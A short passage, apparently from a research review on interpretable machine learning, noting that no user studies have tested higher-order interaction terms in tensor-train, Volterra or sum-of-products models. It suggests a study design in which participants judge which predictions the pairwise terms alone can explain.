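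Nobody appears to have run a user study of tensor trains or Volterra networks, or of terms with three or more features in any trained sum-of-products model. Dubey and colleagues could have tested third-order terms with little extra work, since they had already trained a third-order version of their bird model. Nobody seems to have tested summaries of each order's contribution on people either. Researchers could do this by showing participants such a summary with the model's pair terms, then asking which predictions they could safely explain from the pairs alone.
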